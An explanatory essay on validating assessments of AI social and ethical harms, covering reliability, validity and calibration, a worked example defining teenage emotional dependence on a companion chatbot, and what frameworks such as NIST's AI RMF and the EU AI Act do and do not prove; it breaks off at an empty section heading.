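# How to validate methods for assessing the social and ethical risks of AI

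## What it means to validate an assessment of AI harm

Validating an assessment of AI harm means finding out whether its method gives correct results. Companies assess their systems before release, some regulations require them to, and academics run their own assessments. The result is usually a short judgement, such as "this hiring tool carries a high risk of discrimination" or "this chatbot is safe enough for teenagers", and people act on it. If the judgement is wrong, a harmful system may be released or a useful one withheld.

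Harm means damage to a person, group or institution, such as when a job applicant loses an interview because of her surname, a user cannot get through the evening without his chatbot, or a clinic's patient records leak. A risk is a possible harm, which assessors describe by how likely it is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act also defines risk by likelihood and severity. Each needs separate evidence, since an assessor can be right about how severe a harm would be and badly wrong about how often it will happen.

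### Four ways of assessing risk

The simplest method is to ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation does this with a set procedure for collecting and combining their judgements or probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts and ran three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million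 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

A consensus-based framework sets out a procedure for managing risk that experts and interested parties have agreed on. The best-known example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that NIST, the US standards agency, developed over 18 months with more than 240 organisations.

In a model test, an evaluator examines the AI directly by sending it a set of prompts and scoring the replies. A fixed set of prompts that many people reuse is called a benchmark. To test for dangerous advice, an evaluator might ask a model how to make an explosive device and count how often it complies. Asking about homemade fireworks instead might give a different result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, uses this pair of questions to warn that small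 changes in wording can greatly change a model's score.

Finally, researchers can study the people who use a system. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so loneliness and dependence may have led to longer use as well as resulted from it.

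Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole group, but the researchers note that every participant had a chatbot, so the fall may have come from the holidays or the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave a comparison group word games for three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness between the groups. Assessments of other harms need a comparison too. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a statement from the 2023 Singapore Conference on AI, called for a baseline before a system's release and a check afterwards for any increase in harm, arguing that purely technical tests cannot attribute such an increase correctly.

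In practice the methods overlap. A company may follow a framework that includes testing its model, and then ask experts to interpret the results. An error in any of these steps can carry through to the final judgement.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the degree to which repeating an assessment gives the same result. The same assessor might repeat it a month later or run the same test with reworded prompts, or a second assessor might use the same material. In most assessments of AI harm, the measuring instrument is partly human. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on the scientific quality of risk assessment, counts the analysts and experts as part of the instrument, along with their methods and procedures.

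Qualified raters do not guarantee reliable ratings. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated the mental-health safety of a language model. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean the ratings have almost nothing in common. The paper treats this as a sign that nobody had defined "safe" precisely enough for three people to rate the same thing. That seems the most likely explanation, though agreement this low could also reflect real clinical disagreement.

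High reliability, however, doesn't show that a measurement is correct. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, a woman who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time she steps on it, and so will a neighbour who checks the dial.

A little algebra shows why repetition cannot expose the fault. Write each reading as

X = T + b + E

where T is the person's true weight, b is the constant error (here two kilos) and E is random wobble, unrelated to the true weight. Statisticians define reliability as the share of the variation in readings that comes from true differences between people:

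reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The constant b drops out because adding the same amount to every reading does not change how much the readings vary. Reliability can therefore be perfect whether b is two kilos or twenty. The only way to find b is to weigh something of known weight. Assessors of AI harm can share a constant error in the same way. Ten people who all learned from the same checklist may agree completely and all overlook the same harm. A validator must still check reliability, because a scale whose readings vary by ten kilos is of little use for weighing anyone.

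Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from an assessment. The definition comes from educational and psychological testing, where *Validity*, the first chapter of the field's American *Standards*, defines validity for a particular interpretation of scores and a particular use. On this view, it is a mistake to call a test valid in itself. Someone who uses the faulty scale to check whether they weigh less than 71 kilos will get the wrong answer, but they can still use it to check whether they have lost weight since January, because the constant error cancels when they subtract one reading from another. Similarly, a benchmark might correctly rank two hiring models by how often they prefer one ethnic group without showing how many applicants will lose out on a job.

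Two kinds of validity matter most for AI harm. The first, construct validity, is the degree to which an instrument measures the concept, or construct, that it is meant to measure. Fang and colleagues describe emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot together with a feeling of needing it. Suppose another team used hours of use as an easier substitute. That measure would miss a person who needs a chatbot badly but opens it for only ten minutes a night. It would also give a high score to a translator who keeps one open all day without caring about it. Testing specialists call the first fault construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance.

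*Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites work by Jacobs and Wallach, who found that common fairness metrics often fail to separate the concept of fairness from the formula used to measure it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, adds that a construct validated on humans may not apply to an AI system, and that one that works for one class of system may not work for another. For example, a personality questionnaire may not be valid when a language model answers it.

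Predictive validity is the degree to which assessment results match harms observed later. If an assessment ranks one companion app as riskier than another, users of the first should later experience more harm, provided the two apps have similar users and similar amounts of use. The *Standards* treat such findings as different kinds of evidence for a single overall judgement, and state that strong evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another. The two labels are still useful because each kind of validity requires a different study.

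An assessment that states probabilities is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the Delphi panel had none. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasters in tournaments have given far lower probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, while the panel set it at one million, so the comparison does not show which group is better calibrated.

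Good calibration is also not enough. If one companion app in twenty causes serious harm, an assessor who gives every app a 5% risk, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous app from a harmless one.

### Agreement, compliance and correctness

Suppose the doctors in a hospital agree that nurses should weigh patients in the morning, without shoes, on a hard floor, and accurate ward records show that the nurses did this. If the scale reads two kilos too heavy, a drug dose that depends on the patient's weight will still be wrong.

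People who discuss AI assessments often confuse three claims: that experts agree on the procedure, that the assessor followed it, and that it gives correct results. The evidence for agreement is a list of who took part and what they accepted. An auditor can establish from documents that the assessor followed the procedure. Showing that the results are correct requires evidence from outside the procedure, such as a case with a known answer, an independent measurement, or a count of later harms. Validation tests only whether the results are correct. NIST has kept this distinction clear for its own framework. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves the evaluation of whether the framework works to future activities.

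The confusion is understandable because agreement and compliance are easier to demonstrate and make an assessment feel more solid. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that safety analysts gain confidence from using experts, using several of them, and combining their opinions with a formal technique, and they ask whether that confidence is justified. Similarly, *Evaluation Cards* extracted 730 recommendations on AI evaluation from its 52 studies and found that they focused much more on transparency and reporting than on how to measure properly. Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes, but it doesn't make a bad measurement valid.

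One can fairly object to insisting on correctness when an AI risk has no track record, because an informed panel may then be the best guide anyone has. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, acknowledges that modellers of AI risk cannot check predictions against past outcomes as actuaries do for floods. It argues that a risk model need only inform reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and suggests validating parts of a model where nobody can validate the whole, for instance by running a randomised trial on one risk scenario. The objection is strong for unprecedented catastrophes but much weaker for discrimination, loss of privacy or emotional dependence. Those harms are happening now and researchers can observe them, so expert agreement is a poor substitute for observation.

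### The case for an evaluation science

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, March 2025) makes the fullest argument for treating the validation of AI assessments as a scientific problem. It is a position paper by researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They use "evaluation science" to mean the study of how to build, test and improve evaluations, drawing on measurement theory and safety engineering. The paper argues that static benchmarks, which are often obsolete within months, now inform decisions about release, government purchasing and public policy that they were never fit to support.

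They argue that a science of evaluation would need theories that yield testable hypotheses about the systems under study. Its instruments would need to give consistent results under the same conditions, and those results would need to hold outside the test setting. Researchers would also need to keep refining the instruments as they learned more, whereas they now discard a benchmark that is no longer useful and write another.

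Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older fields. The first is that measurements improved safety when they tracked what happens in the world. Drug developers test in stages to protect patients, and aircraft engineers run simulations before anyone flies. Both kinds of early test need to be backed up by monitoring after release. For example, reports of adverse events revealed heart inflammation in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination. AI evaluation had barely begun to track real-world effects. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered its wider context.

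The thing to measure also changes as knowledge grows. The car industry at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, and responded with lessons, licences and drink-driving laws. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well the car protected the people inside, and later, in Europe, to how well it protected the pedestrians and cyclists it might hit. The paper's AI example is misinformation. Evaluators can check whether a statement is false from the model's output, but they need a study with people to find out whether anyone believes it, and a study of the platforms and institutions around the model to find out how it spreads. A benchmark of factual accuracy covers only the first question, so a developer's "misinformation score" may not measure belief or spread.

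The remaining lesson is about institutions such as the agency the United States set up under a 1966 traffic safety law to test vehicles, enforce standards and order recalls. A later official report estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Evaluating AI in this way costs money. Running HELM, a large public benchmark suite, once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges, and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

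Generative AI also differs from cars and drugs in ways that make evaluation harder. Developers deliberately leave its purpose open, so there is no single job to test it against, and evaluators end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can produce different outputs, which makes it hard to trace a bad result to a design choice. People also form relationships with these systems over months, so some harms develop slowly and in unexpected ways. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat the system as a closed box and observe how it behaves in the settings where people use it.

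The argument rests on analogy, and the paper does not test any assessment method. The figure for lives saved is a single total that does not show how much of the gain came from better measurement. Road deaths are also much easier to count than cases of emotional dependence. The older fields are not uniformly good models either. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found that several industries rely widely on numerical risk analysis, but that there is much less academic research on whether it is valid. AI assessors who borrow from engineering would do better to adopt crash tests and incident databases than the habit of multiplying unchecked probability estimates.

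There is wide agreement that AI risk is poorly measured. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. In the resulting document, *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They find benchmarks and audits often weak because a score may reflect a knack for taking the test, may not carry over to real use, and may fail to capture abstract concepts such as deception. They also note that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. Insurers' methods help with losses that have a price, but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. Better measurement would let developers and regulators work with smaller safety margins.

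The *Singapore Consensus* is itself a product of expert agreement, and it does not count how many benchmarks fail on each point. More recent papers make the same criticism. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice", although its source for this is a 2024 publication from the UK AI Safety Institute. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (October 2026) reports that many evaluators still do not state what they are testing before they begin.

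Validation has to start with the assessor stating the claim and defining the harm. The assessor then looks at what a consensus-based framework offers and how to test it. The next step is to check whether assessors agree, whether independent teams reach the same result on the same system, and how well experts do on questions with known answers. A model test needs evidence that it measures the intended harm, and the results of any method need to be compared with harms that occur when the system is used. Finally, the assessor reports the work so that others can check it and judge how much the evidence supports.

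## Stating the claim and defining the harm

An assessor starts by writing down the conclusion the assessment is meant to support. For others to be able to check this claim, the assessor needs to specify the decision it serves, the system, the people affected and the time span. "This chatbot is safe for teenagers" is too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would disprove it.

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, an app designed for continuing friendly or romantic conversation. Only adults can use it so far, and the company wants to offer it to teenagers. The main worry is that some of them will become emotionally dependent on it. The company's assessor might write:

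- Decision: whether to open the app to users aged 13 to 17 in the UK.
- System: the version planned for release in March, with its memory of past chats and its evening notifications switched on.
- People: teenagers who sign up of their own accord, with a separate result for those who were already lonely.
- Time span: the first six months after signing up.
- Conclusion: fewer than 2 in every 100 of these users become emotionally dependent on the app.

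Changing any of these lines can change the answer. If the assessor tests the model without the notifications, the result concerns a different product. An average over all users can hide a high rate among lonely users. The definition of "user" also matters. *I am here for you* (2025) cites a survey in which about three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, but that figure includes teenagers who talked to ChatGPT about their day. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US survey results in which only 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

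### Why validity depends on the decision

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two kinds of figures on emotional reliance. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations likely to draw out bad replies, which makes the test useful for choosing between the two versions, since both might have scored nearly full marks on an easy test. But the test cannot show how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. From real traffic, the company estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

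Neither figure is enough to decide whether to open a companion app to 13-year-olds. ChatGPT is a different product with different users, and a user can become more dependent on a model even when it replies as its developer intends.

The harm named in the claim also determines what kind of study is suitable, as with misinformation. Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024) make the same point about fairness in *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design*. A single laboratory session can show whether a system produces stereotypes, but finding out whether it reinforces unjust social hierarchies may require following its users over a long period.

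### From a broad concept to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels that lead from a broad concept to a number. It adapts them from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups.

The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text. The level below is the systematised concept, a precise definition that links the idea to things an observer can find. Wallach and colleagues choose groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and list patterns of language that demean them, for example comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They count how often each pattern occurs in an output and add up the counts.

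The measurement instrument applies the definition. It may consist of people who label outputs using written guidelines and a rule for combining their labels, or it may be software trained to find the patterns. The measurements, at the lowest level, are the numbers the instrument produces for a particular set of outputs.

Errors can enter at each step. The assessor may leave something out when turning the broad concept into a definition. The list of patterns in the example omits common slurs, and it also omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which a disabled reader is more likely to notice than an engineer. Some teams skip the definition. For two widely used stereotype benchmarks, paid online workers received only a loose description, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

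People may also mean different things by the same word. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. An instrument can be valid for one meaning and invalid for the other.

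An instrument may fail to match the definition because a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, or because labellers misread their guidelines. When a sound instrument produces misleading measurements, the problem is usually the data. For example, the assessor may have applied the instrument to outputs that ordinary users never see.

The assessor then has to check the scores and work out which step failed. Suppose demeaning text is already known to be a common cause of user complaints, but the scores don't correlate with complaints. The assessor can build a second instrument from the same definition. If its scores do correlate with complaints, the first instrument is probably at fault; if they don't, the definition may be. Wallach and colleagues also recommend that assessors examine the consequences of measuring. For example, a company that uses the scores to block demeaning text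 may also block a disabled user who wants help writing about her own life.

They add that an assessor must repeat these checks whenever someone uses the instrument in a new context. They admit there is no definite answer to how much evidence is enough, but they ask for more when the stakes are high.

### Defining the context and the metric

A precise concept is only part of a claim. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The amount is the metric, and the population and instances make up the context. Like the concept, each of these needs to be defined precisely, turned into a practical procedure, and then applied.

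The paper's example is an imaginary search assistant. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful output, has shown that the assistant can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how common they are. If the team takes its sample from the red-teaming results, it will greatly overestimate the rate in ordinary use. It also has to decide what counts as a single instance, because a reply such as "Yes, they usually are" can look harmless without the question. To measure how common stereotypes are, the team first states the quantity it wants to know and then chooses a formula to estimate it from the sample. Statisticians can then correct for an unrepresentative sample and give a margin of error.

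Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not help assessors choose what to measure or what to use the result for. Assessors have to make both choices when writing the claim.

### The companion chatbot, level by level

The background concept of emotional dependence includes affection for the chatbot, heavy use, distress when it is unavailable, and withdrawal from other people. The assessor cannot use an existing diagnosis, because neither of the main psychiatric manuals recognises a disorder of chatbot use (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*).

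A usable definition can start from *The adaptive ecological trap*, a 2026 study of adolescents that separates dependency from merely frequent use. Adapted to this case, a teenager is emotionally dependent if, for at least a month, all of the following are true:

- She turns to the chatbot first when she is upset, before other people or her own ways of coping.
- She finds it hard to cut down, or becomes distressed when she can't use it.
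- Her use has cost her something, such as sleep, schoolwork or a friendship.

We call this the cost definition. A rival, the felt-need definition, follows Fang and colleagues in counting anyone who is distressed at being separated from the chatbot and feels a need for it, whether or not they have lost anything because of it. Another rival comes from addiction research. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for Chinese students that covers loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects on life. A symptom definition might count anyone with at least three of these four. The table applies the definitions to three imaginary teenagers.

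| Teenager | Cost | Felt need | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila uses the app to cheer herself up, gets very upset when it is down and says she needs it. She can stop when she wants, and her friendships and schoolwork are fine. | No | Yes | No (2 of 4) |
| Tom turns to the app first whenever he is upset. He has tried to cut down and failed, and no longer sees his friends. He doesn't mind when the app is down and says he could live without it. | Yes | No | Yes (3 of 4) |
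| Marcus also turns to it first and has failed to cut down. He gets anxious without it and says he needs it. His sleep, schoolwork and friendships have not suffered. | No | Yes | Yes (3 of 4) |

The felt-need and symptom definitions each count two of the three teenagers, but Leila and Tom each count under only one definition. Comparing only the rates would miss this difference.

Defining dependence by the harm it does suits the decision about opening the app, because the company needs to know how many teenagers the app would harm. It would work poorly as an early warning, because it would not identify Marcus until he had lost something. It also makes dependence harmful by definition, so a study that used only the final count could not test whether dependence leads to harm. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by separating how a person relies on an AI from what happens as a result. The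 assessor can do the same by recording the three parts separately and combining them only for the final count.

The instrument might be a questionnaire with items for each part, supplemented by reports from a parent or teacher, who may notice a lost friendship that the teenager does not mention. Anyone adopting an existing questionnaire needs to read its questions closely first. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, six of which treated it as psychological or emotional dependence. From the questions used in those six, the reviewers found that four measured addictive or compulsive behaviour and only one clearly measured emotional dependence. They could not place the sixth in a single category.

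Vasiliu reports that one of those four studies found that 17% of a large group of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI, and 24% a semester later. The researchers had adapted their questions from a smartphone addiction scale, so the 24% is closer to a rate of compulsive use than to a rate of emotional dependence.

Other teams start from scales for human relationships. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts an existing scale by replacing romantic partners with AI. Five experts rated the new wording 0.96 out of 1 on average, which is good evidence that the questions look relevant and clear but doesn't show that teenagers with high scores are dependent.

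The cut-off also affects who counts as dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on AI scored 2.5 out of 5 on the statement "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", while the others scored 1. A cut-off at 3, the middle of the scale, would miss a typical member of the dependent group.

The assessor can't take measurements yet because no teenagers use the app. Wallach and colleagues warn against replaying messages that people sent to another chatbot, because what users write depends on the replies they have already received. The assessor could simulate users, but would then have to validate the simulation. For a harm that develops over months, a limited trial with parents' consent would be more convincing.

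Existing data on adults can help plan such a trial but cannot replace it. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion or letting it settle emotional judgements. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five histories contained 60.7% of the messages with such behaviour. The metric should be the share of users, because the claim concerns people and a rate per message would mostly describe a few very intense users.

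Signs of actual harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5% of the histories. The researchers had excluded histories that contained only role-play, because a user speaking as a character may not be expressing her own feelings. This exclusion is reasonable for their purpose but could be a mistake when studying teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, links role-play to emotional attachment.

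Suppose 300 teenagers complete the trial and 3 meet the definition of harm. The estimate is 1%, which is below the 2% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the trial has not shown that the claim is true. The company would need a larger trial or a weaker claim.

### Facts, values and the case against measuring

Some critics think no study can validate a judgement about ethics. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical. They object to researchers who treat moral dilemmas as test questions with correct answers, and who assume without argument that ethics is objective. They would rather ask which values a system reflects and whose values they are.

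Their argument is strong against an overall verdict such as "this system is ethical", but the claim about the companion chatbot is narrower and contains questions of fact. Once the assessor has fixed the definition, a study can be right or wrong about how many teenagers become dependent, which ones, and how much sleep or schooling they lose. Validation can address only these factual questions. It can't settle questions of value, which include how bad it is for a 14-year-old to prefer a chatbot to her friends, whether harm to 2 in 100 is acceptable given the comfort that others receive, and who may decide.

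The results of the study by Fang and colleagues raise both kinds of question. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot, than those who talked about whatever they liked. Better measurement could make both findings more precise, but a company would still have to decide whether to accept a little more loneliness in return for a little less dependence.

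The division is not perfectly clean, because values also enter the definition. "Dependence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* counts a choice in measurement as value-laden if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit has no such consequences, so it is not value-laden. Whether to count Marcus as dependent is a value-laden choice, since no observation can settle it and the answer may decide whether the app opens to teenagers.

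The sceptics' best argument is that people who read a number don't see the choices behind it, such as how to define addiction. Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, gave 573 British adults a questionnaire on six symptoms of social media addiction, each rated from 1 to 5. Researchers differ on whether a symptom counts from a rating of 3 or from 4, and on whether an addict must have all six symptoms or more than half. Cheng and colleagues applied all four combinations to the same answers. The share of the sample classed as addicted ranged from 1% to 15%, depending on the rule.

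They favour the most lenient rule because it best matched groups that a statistical method found in the data. But that method used the same answers, so it cannot show how much suffering should count as addiction. A minister who reads "15% of adults are addicted" does not see how the rule was chosen. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science Policy and Democracy*, warns that such indicators can let the value judgements of a few people shape policy while bypassing the normal democratic process.

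An explicit definition lets outsiders see the choice. Without one, Wallach and colleagues argue, outsiders can reach many of these choices only through the instrument, which is hard for non-specialists to examine. A parent may not understand a scoring script, but she can read the three lines of the cost definition and object that her son should not have to lose a friend before he is counted. Refusing to measure would not remove the value judgement, because the company would still decide whether to open the app, using a definition it had not stated.

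Publishing the definition of a harm answers the objection that the definition is hidden, but not the objection about who has the power to choose it. A company can still choose and publish the definition that gives the lowest rate. It would help to fix the definition before anyone sees results and to report the rates under rival definitions as well, though this would not settle whose definition should prevail.

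### Letting affected people help define the harm

Outsiders can most easily take part in defining the harm, because they can discuss it without knowing how to build a classifier. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes one procedure in detail. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers who had answered an open call met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus. They surveyed about 50 users of a public database of AI incidents, drafted a list of harms and sent it to outside experts for comment. They then used the draft to label real incidents from the database, compared their labels, and revised the definitions wherever people had classified the same incident differently. The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

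Labelling real cases is the most useful part to copy, because people can agree on a sentence and still apply it differently. The weakness is the open call, which attracts people with time and an existing interest. Most of the named authors work at universities.

A smaller project can involve the people it concerns more closely. Alexandrova and Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to produce a shared definition of thriving. They argue that when research informs public policy, the value judgement in such a concept should come from a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake. Tennison (2025), in *The thick and thin of public involvement*, distinguishes "thick" involvement, which requires people to think hard about a question, from "thin" involvement, which collects quick reactions, as a pop-up asking teenagers whether they feel dependent would.

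For the companion chatbot, the assessor could meet with teenagers who have used such apps, including some who stopped because the apps were harming them, and separately with parents and with school counsellors. Before seeing any draft definition, each group would discuss Leila, Tom and Marcus and say which of them they would worry about and why. The assessor would then revise the definition, try it on new cases and record the objections that remain.

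*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that matching measures to the values of those affected does not make the measures politically legitimate, and that the case for matching them rests on an unsupported premise. Assessors who accept this argument still have a practical reason to ask teenagers, who may know of forms of dependence that no adult on the team has thought of. If teenagers and parents still disagree about Marcus, the assessor can report the rate under each group's definition and let whoever is accountable for the decision choose which definition to use.

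## What consensus-based frameworks offer and how to test them

A consensus-based framework gives assessors who have written down a claim a procedure for assessing it, one that many people have already debated. An agency or standards body usually drafts the text, invites comments and revises it until the interested parties can accept it. The final text lists what a careful organisation should do. To find out whether organisations that follow it reach correct conclusions about harm, researchers need to study the framework itself.

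### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed NIST to write its framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) reports that the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

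Govern concerns the whole organisation. Senior managers take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the organisation trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them safely. It also prepares for failures in data or software from others. The company with the companion chatbot would name the executive responsible for the decision to admit teenagers.

Under map, a team describes what one system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what it cannot do and what harm its errors could cause. The entries that matter most to a validator are the organisation's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear, and the likelihood and size of each impact. The team may base its estimates of impact on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders "or other data". After mapping, the organisation should know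 enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

The measure function covers testing before release and regularly afterwards. NIST wants teams to state the uncertainty in their results, compare them with benchmarks and let independent reviewers look at the work. The manage function covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how, which may mean changing the system or withdrawing it.

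NIST lets organisations choose which categories to use and says that the listed actions are not a checklist. It sets no level of acceptable risk. It also names the lack of agreement on robust measurement methods as one of the field's problems. A team that follows the framework has to measure emotional dependence, and must therefore find its own instrument.

Version 1.0 of NIST's framework is still current. NIST is revising it and has meanwhile added a companion document on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure (April 2026). *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's web page on its AI work, still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

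### ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 23894 is the international counterpart, published in February 2023 by two standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations. It applies ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the two standards to structure its review. Under both standards, an organisation sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, and analyses how likely and how severe it would be. It then compares the results with its criteria, reduces any risks that don't meet them, and assesses those risks again. Companies can be certified against the related ISO/IEC 42001 but not against ISO/IEC 23894, which only gives guidance.

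The EU AI Act makes a similar procedure mandatory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system may harm people under 18. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

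Article 27 also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. These are mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that wants to screen job applicants with AI would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not. The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the tool, and what the council will do if the harm occurs.

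Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

### What following a framework proves

Suppose two companies want to offer the same companion chatbot to teenagers. Both follow NIST's framework and use the cost definition of dependence. The first finds 5 complaints among 10,000 adult users and estimates the likelihood of dependence at 0.05%. The second runs a trial with 300 teenagers, finds 9 who meet the definition, and estimates it at 3%. NIST's list of permitted evidence covers both approaches. An auditor checking the records would find that each company had identified the impact, estimated its likelihood and documented the source.

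The two estimates differ by a factor of 60, so at least one is far off. The trial is much better evidence, since few teenagers who lose a friendship over a chatbot will write to the company about it. But the compliance records don't show which estimate is better.

Even if both companies had estimated 1.5%, one with a tolerance of 2% would open the app and one with a tolerance of 1% would not. They would disagree only about how much harm to accept, a choice NIST leaves to them.

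The largest AI developers' safety frameworks already differ in this way. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers would withhold a model or stop developing it once it reached a dangerous level of capability, while others would require stronger safeguards as capability increased. Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. One compares its new model with what people can do unaided, another with its own previous model, and another with what competitors have already released. The same model can therefore look dangerous when compared with what people can do unaided but harmless when compared with competitors' models.

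Compliance still shows that the organisation named someone responsible, described the system and its users, and wrote down its reasoning. A validator needs those records because without them there may be no stated conclusion to test.

### The case for consensus

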